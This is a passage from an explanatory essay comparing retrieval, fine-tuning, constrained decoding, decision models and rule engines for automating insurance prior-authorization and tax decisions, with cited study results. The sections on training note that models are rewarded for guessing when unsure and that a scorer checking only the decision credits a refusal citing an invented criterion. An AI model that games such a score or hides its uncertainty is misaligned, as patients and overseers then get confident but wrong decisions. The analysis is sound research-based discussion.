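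The researchers did not correct the commercial tools' scores as fully, so 92% isn't directly comparable with 58% and 64%. But in the three sets of questions they checked for every tool, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 extra findings were right, compared with 7 of STARA's 9. Lexis+ AI changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all states at once.

STARA still missed 69 provisions that the survey listed. To save computing time, it first filtered the statutes by keyword, which sometimes removed a provision with unusual wording. It also searched only statutes, while some states put the rule in a regulation. Either error would produce the answer "no", with nothing to show that a provision had been missed.

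In medicine, retrieval can make a strong model worse. Kim and colleagues had 18 experts judge each stage of a standard retrieval system. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and 31% of questions got no relevant passage. Retrieval reduced the share of GPT-4o's responses that were factual from 68% to 62%. On held-out exam questions, it lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. A version that rewrote the search queries and filtered out irrelevant passages helped seven of nine models, but not the two strongest.

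A little algebra shows why. Let $r$ be the chance that the search finds what the model needs, $a$ the model's accuracy when it does, $b$ its accuracy when the search returns something else, and $c$ its accuracy with no retrieval. Retrieval helps if

$$ra + (1-r)b > c.$$

Suppose retrieval finds the right passage 80% of the time ($r$), and the model then answers correctly 97% of the time ($a$). If the model scores 95% without retrieval and 85% when irrelevant passages distract it, retrieval slightly lowers its accuracy, to 94.6%. On questions about an insurer's own policy, the model might score only 60% unaided and 55% when distracted, so retrieval would raise its accuracy to 88.6%. Kim and colleagues likewise argue that the best reasons to use retrieval in medicine are recent guidelines, local protocols and patients' records, none of which their exam questions covered. An insurer's coverage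 policy is another source of this kind.

The best recent result for free-writing models comes from writing prior authorization requests. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested three commercial models on writing doctors' requests for 45 scenarios that physicians had validated. The letters scored above 97% on average and no clinical hallucinations were detected, but they lacked administrative details that would have to come from other systems. Each model wrote only 45 letters, so its true rate of letters with clinical hallucinations could still be as high as about 6%. Writing a persuasive request is also easier than deciding whether to grant it, because the writer can choose what to emphasise.

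Another model could check for the remaining errors. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of them, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 55.0%. If both figures come from the same counts, about six in ten of its alarms were false. It also took an average of 15 steps per excerpt. A checker like this would catch many bad letters, but staff would spend much of their time reviewing good ones.

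It is hard to say how much retrieval has improved since 2024. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and that each tests particular tools on a different task. None of them covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may misread passages less often. The results do suggest that the design of the search matters about as much as the model. A carefully built system found rules that government attorneys had missed, while two well-known products were not much better than a coin toss on the same questions.

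### What fine-tuning changes

Retrieval leaves the neural network as it was. Fine-tuning adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine the probability of each token. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model a prompt with the answer they want and adjust the weights to reduce the loss

$$L = -\ln P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

If the model gives the right decision a probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.20. At 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. Training therefore adjusts the model a lot for answers it gets badly wrong and very little for those it already gets right.

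However long it continues, no answer's probability reaches zero. The network gives each possible answer a score, and a formula called softmax turns scores into probabilities. With two answers and scores $z_1$ and $z_2$,

$$P(\text{answer 1}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}.$$

If training raises the gap between the scores to 7, the right answer has a probability of 99.9%, and the model still gives the wrong one about once in 1,100 attempts. Kalai and Vempala (2023) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that any model that gives every string a positive probability must sometimes produce falsehoods. These falsehoods could be so rare that nobody would care. Always picking the most probable token would avoid the error on this file, though not necessarily on a reworded one.

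Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of example answers. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a person or program scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. Suppose a model decides a file four times, and two decisions are right and score 1 while the other two are wrong and score 0. A common form of the method subtracts the average score, 0.5, from each, so the right answers get +0.5 and become more probable, and the wrong ones get -0.5 and become less probable. A model can learn ways of working through a file that no reviewer wrote down. But training rewards only what the score measures. If the program checks only the decision, a correct refusal that cites an invented criterion still scores 1.

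Specialised training can improve a model in its own field. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes BloombergGPT, which the financial data company Bloomberg trained mainly on its own archive. It beat general models of the GPT-3 generation on financial tasks but did less well outside finance. GPT-4, a general model, then overtook it even on financial tasks. Bloomberg trained its model from scratch, which costs much more than fine-tuning, but a newer general model can overtake a fine-tuned model too. An insurer that spends months fine-tuning a model to read back-pain files may find that the next general model reads them better.

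### Learning new facts and forgetting old ones

Fine-tuning is better at teaching a model how to do a task than at teaching it facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed this with Google's PaLM 2. They asked the model each simple factual question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and labelled a fact "unknown" if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned it on various mixtures of known and unknown facts.

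The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and as it learned them, it got worse at questions outside the training set. Each unknown fact it learned reduced its accuracy by roughly as much as each known one raised it. In the most extreme case, a model trained only on unknown facts until it had memorised them all, and its accuracy on questions that the original model had answered reliably was 55.8%. When the researchers stopped the training early, before the model had learned many of the new facts, it scored 95.6% on the same questions. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts from the training data avoided most of the harm, but then the model didn't learn them.

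Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, largely solved this problem for small models. They first reproduced it. When they trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. They then added a second term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{distill}}.$$

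The new term penalises the model when its probabilities differ from those of an earlier copy of itself, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With this term, the fall shrank to about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before.

These side effects aren't limited to fine-tuning on lists of facts. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on 15,000 examples of following ordinary instructions. A judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to a reference 50.5% of the time, up from 38.8%, but the fine-tuned model's accuracy on separate factual questions fell 7.4 points from its peak. The penalty reduced that loss to 1.7 points without making the answers less helpful.

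Similarity seems to cause the forgetting. When the invented places in the training data had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", the model began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they had names like "Loc_fcfb42", it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Teaching a model an amended policy could therefore cause forgetting, because a new criterion closely resembles the one it replaces and those for neighbouring scans. This is an extrapolation, since Kaplan and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. Much larger models may forget less.

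Retrieval and fine-tuning differ most when a rule changes. With retrieval, someone replaces a document. Wampler and colleagues cite reports of significant savings compared with retraining. If the model is fine-tuned, someone has to find and relabel the examples the change made wrong, retrain the model and repeat the tests. Most designers would therefore be wise to keep the rules in documents and use fine-tuning for skills that change slowly, such as recognising what counts as an exercise plan.

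### Why training rewards guessing

If a model could identify the cases it was likely to get wrong, it could send them to a nurse. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that current methods instead train models to guess when they are uncertain.

Part of their argument concerns pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one, so a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will also state false birthdays. They derive the approximate bound

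$$\text{rate of false outputs} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{rate of misjudging validity}.$$

Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of those in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. One insurer's requirement for an exercise plan is similarly arbitrary and may appear only a few times in the training data.

This doesn't make hallucination inevitable, since a model can always answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models rarely do because of how they are tested. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for that answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who train models to do well on such tests will get models that guess. Retrieval doesn't change this incentive, because guessing still scores higher on average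 when the search fails.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

An insurer could use the same scoring when it fine-tunes a model with reinforcement learning. If it gave 1 point for a correct decision and 0 for everything else, including "send to a nurse", it would train the model never to refer a case. If an error is as bad as 6.25 referrals, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 84%, so the insurer should subtract 5.25 points for a wrong decision. Referring is then the best choice in exactly the cases where Chow's rule recommends it. But the model still has to learn which cases are doubtful, and the agents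 in the Princeton tests were poor at that.

### The case for keeping the free-writing model

The strongest reason to rely on these fixes is that written policies and patients' files are already in the format that language models handle best. Nobody has to translate a policy into code, guess which facts will matter or design a form to record them. When the insurer publishes a new policy, the system can use it the same day. Every patient gets a decision without waiting for a nurse, however unusual the case.

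The insurer can also benefit from other people's research by replacing the model with a better one while keeping its documents. GPT-4 outperformed BloombergGPT, which suggests that the insurer should do so. The system should be compared with people rather than with perfection. STARA answered questions that a team of attorneys had spent months on, using about 3.3 hours of computing per question for all fifty states, and found many rules that the attorneys had missed.

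This argument is good, and it is probably decisive for tasks where staff check the output anyway, such as drafting a doctor's request. It is weaker for automatic refusals. With a corrected accuracy of 92%, STARA still got 8% of questions wrong, ten times the 0.8% in the scan example. Changing models also takes work, since Kim and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with and without retrieval whenever the model, the search method or the documents change.

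For the back-pain patient whose file has no exercise plan, the two fixes address different failures.

| Failure | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Citing another insurer's criterion | Mostly repairs it, if the right policy is in the prompt | Makes it rarer |
| Applying a withdrawn criterion | Repairs it, if staff remove the old version | May make it worse until someone retrains the model |
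| Overlooking the need for a plan | Helps by supplying the passage | Helps if past reviewers enforced the requirement |
| Misreading the doctor's note | No effect | Makes it rarer |
| Deciding differently when the note is reworded | Little effect | May help if the examples include rewordings |
| Guessing instead of sending the file to a nurse | No effect | Better or worse, depending on how training scores a referral |
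| Giving a reason that didn't cause the decision | Adds a citation that the patient can check | No direct effect |

An insurer that used both retrieval and fine-tuning would have a system that usually finds the right policy and usually reads the note correctly. Its remaining errors would be harder to spot than those of a model that uses neither. Anyone who opens the policy can see that a refusal cites an invented criterion, but a refusal that cites the correct passage and misreads the note looks correct until someone checks the file.

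No constrained design stops a model from misreading the note, so an insurer that uses a rule engine has as much reason to fine-tune its model as one that doesn't. Both designs can also use retrieval. Pokharel and colleagues' system for coverage policies, which ends in coded rules, first searches for the relevant policy language.

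## Limiting the model to a fixed set of answers

Fine-tuning can make an invented criterion rare, but the network still gives it some probability. The software that picks the tokens can set that probability to zero. This technique, called constrained decoding, guarantees that the output is one of the answers the designers allowed, but not that it is correct. It can also make a wrong answer harder to notice.

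### How software blocks tokens

Designers begin by describing the allowed outputs. For a short decision, a list of labels is enough. For longer outputs they write a grammar, which is a set of rules that generates every allowed text and no others, or a schema, which lists the fields of a form and the values each can hold. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to an allowed output. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. If $Z_i$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $i$, each allowed token gets the new probability

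$$P_C(w_i \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}) = \frac{P(w_i \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})}{Z_i}.$$

Suppose an insurer allows three answers: "approved", "nurse review" and "not covered". For one request, the model's probabilities for the first token are 0.24 for "approved", 0.16 for "nurse", 0.40 for "not" and 0.20 for "The", which would begin a full sentence. The software blocks "The" and divides the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.80, so they become 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50.

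After "not", the model would write "enough" 90% of the time, as part of "not enough information", and "covered" only 10% of the time. Because the software blocks "enough", the model always writes "covered" after "not". The request now has a 50% chance of being refused, although the model would have refused it only 4% of the time without the restriction.

| Answer | Model's own probability | Whole answers rescaled | Tokens blocked one at a time |
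|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 24% | 55% | 30% |
| Nurse review | 16% | 36% | 20% |
| Not covered | 4% | 9% | 50% |

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated this distortion in Mixtral-8x7B. They asked the model for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit, and after a 0 the software could only produce 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives exact figures under the same grammar for a model that assigns equal probability to all 17 allowed strings. The string 00000 should appear once in 17 attempts, but blocking tokens one at a time produces it in half of them.

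To remove the distortion, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would go on to complete an allowed answer. In the insurer's example, that chance is 0.1 after "not" and 1 after the other two tokens, which gives the proportions in the middle column. *GrammarRL* (2026) notes that an exact calculation is generally impractical for long outputs because it has to cover every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' method estimates the chance by generating many outputs and giving less weight to beginnings that turned out to be dead ends. Its first output is no better than one from ordinary blocking, so the method helps little when a system generates only one output per decision.

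A short list of labels doesn't need any of this, because the software can calculate the probability of each complete label or use codes such as "A", "B" and "C" that are only one token long. But even correct rescaling discards information. The middle column doesn't show that the model would have written "not enough information" 36% of the time.

### Whether fixed formats harm reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) raised a separate concern, that models reason less well when they must answer in a fixed format. It compared free prose with formats such as JSON, which puts data in labelled fields. On reasoning puzzles, models generally did worse as the format became stricter. Stricter formats often did no harm on classification tasks, and they made Gemini 1.5 Flash much better at choosing among 49 diagnoses. Some of the harm arose because a model gave its answer before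 reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo did this in every JSON-mode response when asked to join the last letters of several names.

Kurt, whose company .txt develops software for constrained decoding, objected in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was unfair. One of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. After Kurt corrected the prompts, Llama-3-8B scored slightly higher with a fixed format than without one on all three puzzles (78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%). Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, confirmed this for Llama but not for GPT-4o-mini. On a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, GPT-4o-mini scored 95% in free prose and 90% with an enforced schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, it scored 93% and 66%.

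Later, *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it separately. Asking six open models for a format lowered their accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. Accuracy fell mainly where the format made a response much shorter or longer than usual. Three recent commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, but enforcement could still cause large losses. When the software forced GPT-5.4-nano to write in XML, another format with labelled fields, its accuracy on maths problems fell by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem.

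The size of the form probably matters too. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy in Lee and colleagues' tests, but in Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), its accuracy on hard maths problems dropped from 88.7% to 52.5%. Fan's form was much longer, with fields for the known values, the approach, and each step with its verification, and many of Haiku's responses ran out of space. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost no accuracy with the same form. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a difference of only 7 answers out of 133.

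Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proved in *Constrained Decoding* that blocking tokens can't make the correct answer less likely, as long as that answer is allowed and the prompt and any prior reasoning stay the same. This is because blocking divides the answer's probability by numbers that are never greater than 1. In the insurer's example, all three allowed answers became more likely. The paper's experiments with open models mostly support this, and telling the software something about the answer, such as that it has exactly four letters, produced gains of up to 17.4%.

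However, the proof treats an unusable answer as equally bad as a wrong one. Suppose the insurer should approve the request and its software always takes the most probable token. Without the constraint, the model writes "not enough information". The next program doesn't recognise that answer, so a person looks at the file. With the constraint, the model writes "not covered" and the insurer refuses the scan. Each answer counts as one error in a measure of accuracy, but only the constrained system's error is silent.

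Blocking tokens generally seems to do little harm to reasoning, but making a model fill in a form before it has worked out the answer can do a lot of harm. The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely first. In one version, the model answers in prose and a second request converts the answer to the required format. This improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format that Lee and colleagues tested, and reduced it in only two. In Fan's tests, it raised Haiku's score from 54% to 82%, compared with 89% for free prose. But it roughly doubles the amount of text the system generates. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a version that requires less text, in which the model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token and the software then starts blocking tokens. Nguyen and colleagues found that this added fewer than 15 tokens.

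With either version, an invented criterion in the model's reasoning can't appear in a template letter, but it can still determine the label.

### Models that score options without writing

Constrained decoding produces a valid label but not a calibrated probability that the label is right (Rafe and Das, 2026, *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*). Decision models, also called System One models, are a newer kind of model that aim to provide this probability. They read a case and a list of options and return a probability for each option without writing any text. Jev, a general-purpose commercial service from TypeSafe, was the first to use this name.

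*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Brazilian software company Softplan, presents a version that an organisation trains for its own decisions and runs on its own computers. Its main example is a public legal office that has to send each court notice to the right department. The model has about 313 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. It answers three types of question. For the scan request, an insurer might ask it to choose which active treatment the note describes, rate the urgency on a scale, and answer yes or no to whether the patient has foot drop.

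An ordinary language model reads the options one after another, so each can affect how it reads the next. In a narrow decision model, the network processes each option using only the case, the question and that option's description. All the options for a question share the same position number, so the network has no information about their order. A small additional network then compares them, also without that information, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Questions are isolated from each other in the same way, so asking about foot drop can't change the answer about treatment.

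Antunes and colleagues shuffled the options in 905 questions, and none of the model's answers changed. A small language model they hadn't trained for the task changed its answer 41% of the time, although its overall accuracy stayed about the same.

A model that is unaffected by order can still be affected by wording. Antunes and colleagues cite a test by Rafe and Das in which swapping the labels "yes" and "no" between two descriptions changed about half of Jev's answers. Antunes and colleagues also warn that short, natural additions to a case can flip a decision model's answer, and that their own design does not prevent this.

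The model reads a description of each option, so an organisation can change its list without retraining. So far this works only moderately well. On 165 synthetic notices for fictitious organisations that the model had never seen, it found the right department 37.6% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a keyword search. Its accuracy at identifying the purpose of a bank customer's message fell from 95% with four options to 70% with 77.

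The test on real documents had a better result, but it is hard to interpret. The model sorted 9,092 court documents into 28 types and matched Softplan's existing language model on 91.2% of them. A simple classifier based on word counts matched it on 90.2%, although it did much worse on rare types. Nobody checked the labels by hand for this comparison, so an answer that repeated the existing model's mistake counted as correct. The results also come from a single training run. The researchers leave a full evaluation on real decisions to a later paper.

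Antunes and colleagues advise against training the model to give an answer that a written rule already defines. Code can combine the model's probabilities instead. If the model gives a 90% chance that the patient had active treatment and an 80% chance that it lasted six weeks, and the policy requires both, the code returns 72%, assuming the two are independent. The insurer can then see which fact is more doubtful.

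### Calibration and the choice of a threshold

For example, an insurer could check a model's calibration by grouping 1,000 of its past decisions by stated confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its actual accuracy.

| Stated confidence | Requests | Correct decisions | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| 90% | 250 | 200 | 80% |
| 70% | 150 | 90 | 60% |

This model is overconfident by 3 points in the first group and by 10 points in each of the other two. The average gap, weighted by the number of requests, is 5.8 points. Researchers call this the expected calibration error and usually write it as a decimal, here 0.058.

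Suppose the insurer lets the model decide when its confidence is at least 90% and sends the rest to a nurse. The model then decides 850 requests. Based on its stated confidence, about 37 of those decisions should be wrong, but 80 actually are. Raising the threshold to 95% reduces the errors to 30 but also lowers coverage from 85% to 60%. An insurer that sets the threshold by Chow's rule should therefore use the model's actual accuracy rather than its stated confidence.

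Developers can often correct overconfidence after training by dividing the model's scores by a constant before applying softmax. If two options' scores differ by 4, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 98%. Dividing the scores by 2 reduces the gap to 2 and the probability to 88%, without changing the options' ranking. For questions with a list of options, this correction reduced the narrow decision model's calibration error from 0.188 to 0.033. The model's average confidence fell from 86.5% to 69.8%, close to its accuracy of 67.8%. But the error on yes-or-no questions rose from 0.012 to 0.030, and the same correction made the probabilities worse on public datasets. An insurer would therefore need to fit the correction to its own cases and check it again when those cases change.

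The insurer should also choose the threshold using one set of cases and measure the error rate on another, since the threshold that does best on one set may have done so partly by luck. Rafe and Das also use a stricter method. They fix 50 possible thresholds in advance and accept one only if a statistical test, adjusted for the number of thresholds tried, rules out an error rate above 5%. Even a threshold that lets through only correct decisions needs at least 122 of them to pass. The chosen threshold has at least a 90% chance of keeping the error rate at or below 5%, as long as new cases resemble the ones in the test.

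Code should apply the threshold, not the model. When a small model scheduled meetings, Sun found the same advantage as in the directory search. On requests with four details missing, success rose from 10% to 100% when code chose the next step.

### When every listed answer is wrong

A fixed list guarantees that the system returns a listed answer, but the correct answer may not be on the list. Suppose an insurer's system can only answer "approve", "refuse" or "request documents", and a clinic mistakenly requests a lower back scan for a patient with neck pain and weakness in one arm. If the insurer approves the request, it pays for a scan of the wrong part of the body. If it refuses, it tells the patient to try six weeks of treatment for a back problem they don't have. If it requests documents, the clinic sends the same complete notes again. Someone needs to call the clinic and correct the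 request, but none of the three answers leads to that call.

A confidence threshold may not catch this. For example, an unconstrained model might assign a probability of 90% to answering that the request names the wrong body part, 9.2% to refusing, 0.6% to requesting documents and 0.2% to approving. When the software removes the first answer, which is not on the list, and rescales the others, the probability of "refuse" rises from 9.2% to 92%. The new figure passes a 90% threshold, although it only measures how likely "refuse" is relative to the other two listed answers.

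Adding "none of these" to the list lets the model report that no listed answer fits, and code can send those cases to a nurse. But this only works if the model uses the option when it should. Antunes and colleagues tested their model on 627 questions that offered this option, which was correct for 146 of them. With a cut-off of 50%, the model detected only a quarter of those 146 and raised a false alarm on 2.5% of the other questions.

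Their model also scores how well each option fits the case without comparing the options with each other. If even the best option fits badly, the software can treat the case as "none of these". This caught 66% of the cases in the same test, but the false alarm rate rose to 29%. It also flagged 58% of a sample of real court documents that the existing classifier could not place in any of the 28 types. The other 42% would have appeared to belong to one of those types.

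The value of the more sensitive method depends on how often the list lacks the correct answer. In the test, the method caught about 60 more of these cases than the explicit option did and raised about 127 more false alarms, or roughly two for each extra case. That would be worthwhile for an insurer that considers an error as bad as 6.25 referrals. But "none of these" was correct for 23% of the test questions. If it were correct for only 1% of scan requests and the detection rates stayed the same, each extra case caught would come with about 64 unnecessary referrals.

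## Letting the model read the case and a rule engine decide it

In the last of the five designs for the scan request, the model only fills in a form and a rule engine makes the decision, whereas a model that picks from a fixed list still makes the decision itself. This design suits policies made of thresholds and exceptions, because software can apply them the same way every time. But everything the decision depends on has to be translated into a formal language first. In experiments on tax law, the design greatly reduced the cost of some models' errors but increased the cost of others'.

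### From a sentence to a tax bill

Someone first has to encode the rules, which can be done once for all cases. The language model then restates each case as formal facts, and the engine applies the rules to those facts to derive an answer.

The idea is much older than language models. In 1986, Sergot, Kowalski and colleagues encoded the British Nationality Act 1981 as a computer program (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, *Confidently Wrong*, 2026). They used Prolog, a language in which a program is a set of facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by trying to prove the answer from them.

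Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) did the same for US tax law in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*. To build the dataset, known as SARA, they simplified nine sections of the tax code and wrote 376 short cases. In 100 of these, the question is how much tax someone owes, and in the rest it is whether a statement about the case is true. They translated every rule and case into Prolog by hand, and the program answered every question correctly.

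Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) use one of the tax cases as an example in *Solving Versus Verifying*. Alice was paid $39,212 in 2017 and Bob had no income. They married on 3 February that year and are filing separate returns. In the format that Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reasoners or Translators?*, a model could write this as:

```
income_(alice_income).
agent_(alice_income, alice).
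amount_(alice_income, 39212).
start_(alice_income, "2017-12-31").
marriage_(wedding).
start_(wedding, "2017-02-03").
agent_(wedding, bob).
agent_(wedding, alice).
```

The first four lines record that there was income, that Alice received it, how much it was and when it arrived. The other four describe the marriage. The question becomes `tax(alice,2017,Amount)`, and Prolog searches for the amount that the rules imply.

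1. Alice is married and the facts include no joint return, so the rates for married people who file separately apply.
2. She can deduct $3,000 plus an exemption of $2,000 for herself. Bob has no income, so she gets another $2,000 for him. That leaves $32,212 of taxable income.
3. The tax is $2,767.50 plus 28% of everything above $18,450. This comes to $6,620.86, or $6,621 after rounding.

None of the eight lines mentions Bob's income, so the rules calculate it as zero. If Bob had earned $5,000 and the model had left it out, the engine would still have granted the second exemption, and Alice's bill would have been $560 too low. The model can also confuse roles, because in this format the "agent" of a payment is the person who pays, but the "agent" of a job is the employee. Holzenberger and colleagues warn that small mistakes can lead to catastrophic failure.

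Kordjamshidi and colleagues use a prompt that instructs the model not to enter conclusions that the rules should derive, such as Alice's taxable income. A model could still enter such a conclusion and so bypass the rules, unless software rejected every fact outside an approved list.

### What the engine guarantees

Rule engines are particularly useful for exceptions to exceptions. Simpson and colleagues invented a law under which spacecraft crew need 500 flight hours and a licence ($A$). People aged 60 or over are exempt ($B$), unless the mission is orbital ($C$). Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless ($D$). An applicant meets the requirement if

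$$A \lor (B \land \neg C) \lor D,$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through $D$ alone.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected that applicant all three times. It got 61 of 68 spacecraft cases right, and when the researchers ran each of the seven failed cases ten times, it was wrong on all 70 attempts. A prompt written to fix the problem cut wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals. GPT-5.4 had no trouble with the spacecraft cases. By April, most of Claude's errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed.

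The engine got everything right, but this is weak evidence for the whole design. Simpson and colleagues' company, Aethis, develops the engine. The test involved no translation, because the engine ran the benchmark's own formal rules on facts already in a table. The researchers state that they guarantee only that the engine executes the rules, not that the rules match the law.

Encoding statutes also takes a lot of work. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) says earlier rule-based systems failed to scale because translating statutes took "immense manual effort". Language models could do some of this work. In *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025), models built the formal version of the tax rules. According to Kordjamshidi and colleagues, between 78% and 88% of the answers came within 10% of the right tax. That is impressive for automatic encoding,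 but a tax office would need much higher accuracy.

### What wrong tax answers cost

Jurayj and colleagues tested how much a rule engine helps on SARA's 100 tax-amount cases. They compared three methods.

- **Direct answer.** The model reads the rules and the case and calculates the tax.
- **Own program.** The model reads the same text but writes a Prolog program containing the relevant rules and facts. If the program fails or runs for more than 10 seconds, the system refers the case to a person.
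- **Facts only.** People have already encoded the rules. The model sees the five most similar cases with their correct translations, and then translates the new case.

The last design is the only one in which the model can't misapply a rule. A model that writes its own program can get the rules wrong as well as the facts.

The researchers then estimated what each method would cost if its operator paid for the mistakes. If $y$ is the tax owed and $\hat{y}$ is the system's answer, the cost of a case is

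$$\begin{cases} \hat{y}-y & \text{if the answer is too high,}\\ 0.2\,(y-\hat{y}) & \text{if it is too low by more than } \max(\$5{,}000,\ 0.1y),\\ \$270 & \text{if the system refers the case,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The 20% is the real US penalty for a substantial understatement, and $270 is what the average American spends on filing. For Alice, who owes $6,621, an answer of $7,021 would cost $400, and an answer of $0 would cost about $1,324. But an answer of $2,000 would cost nothing, because it is less than $5,000 too low.

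| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Referred | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 ± 2,637.94 |
| o3 | Own program | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 ± 22.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct answer | 22 | 78 | 0 | $739.45 ± 474.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Own program | 11 | 43 | 46 | $2,099.13 ± 1,253.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Direct answer | 74 | 26 | 0 | $304.29 ± 225.57 |
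| DeepSeek-R1 | Direct answer, asked twice | 66 | 12 | 22 | $94.20 ± 59.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Own program | 38 | 10 | 52 | $249.64 ± 84.77 |
| GPT-5 | Direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 ± 288.41 |
| GPT-5 | Own program | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 ± 29.21 |
| GPT-5 | Facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 ± 10.34 |

Referring every case would cost $270. None of the nine models that Jurayj and colleagues tested brought the cost below that by answering each case directly in a single attempt, not even GPT-5, which got 76 of the 100 cases right.

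The rule engine made the biggest difference to OpenAI's o3, whose cost fell by more than 99%, mainly because its errors were smaller. An average error cost about $14,600 when o3 answered directly and about $136 when it wrote a program. o3 also made about a third as many errors with the engine. DeepSeek-V3 gave fewer wrong answers with the engine too, but its average error cost almost five times as much.

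The margins in the table are 90% confidence intervals, and they are wide because a few cases dominate the averages. The median tax bill in SARA's tax-amount cases is $17,400, but the largest is over $2.2 million. DeepSeek-V3's two intervals overlap, so its apparent decline might be due to chance, but o3's improvement is far too large to be explained that way.

Some of the benefit doesn't come from formal logic. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for a direct answer twice and referred the case if the two answers differed, the cost fell to $94.20, compared with $249.64 for its own programs. The intervals for the two costs don't overlap, though they come close. Asking twice is also much easier to build than a rule engine. However, asking o3 twice still cost $3,472.29 per case, because o3 sometimes gave the same expensive wrong answer both times.

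The lowest figure, $15.78, needs some unpacking. Five referrals account for $13.50 of it, so the nine wrong answers cost only $228 in total. Many of them may have been costly to the government but free under the formula, like the $2,000 answer for Alice. Requiring two matching translations removed three of GPT-5's wrong answers, but the cost rose to $29.28 because five more cases went to a person. (The paper's text credits the $15.78 to this stricter version, but its table credits it to a single translation.)

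An insurer would weigh errors differently. If each error were as bad as 6.25 referrals, as in the scan example, GPT-5's results with a single translation would be as bad as 61 referrals per 100 cases. The older GPT-4.1 with two matching translations got 5 cases wrong and referred 14, which would be equivalent to 45 referrals, the lowest total of any system in the study. If each error were as bad as 100 referrals, the best choice would be a version of GPT-4.1 that answered only when its direct answer matched the engine's. That version referred 53 cases and got the other 47 right. When two very different methods produce the same number, that is good evidence that the number is correct, although 47 cases are too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent.

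Translating a case into a form the rule engine can use seems to be a different skill from reasoning about it. With the human-encoded rules, DeepSeek-V3 got 78 cases right and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 only 40, although R1 was much better at answering directly. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that training may lead reasoning models to work through a problem themselves rather than translate the text.

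### When the numbers change

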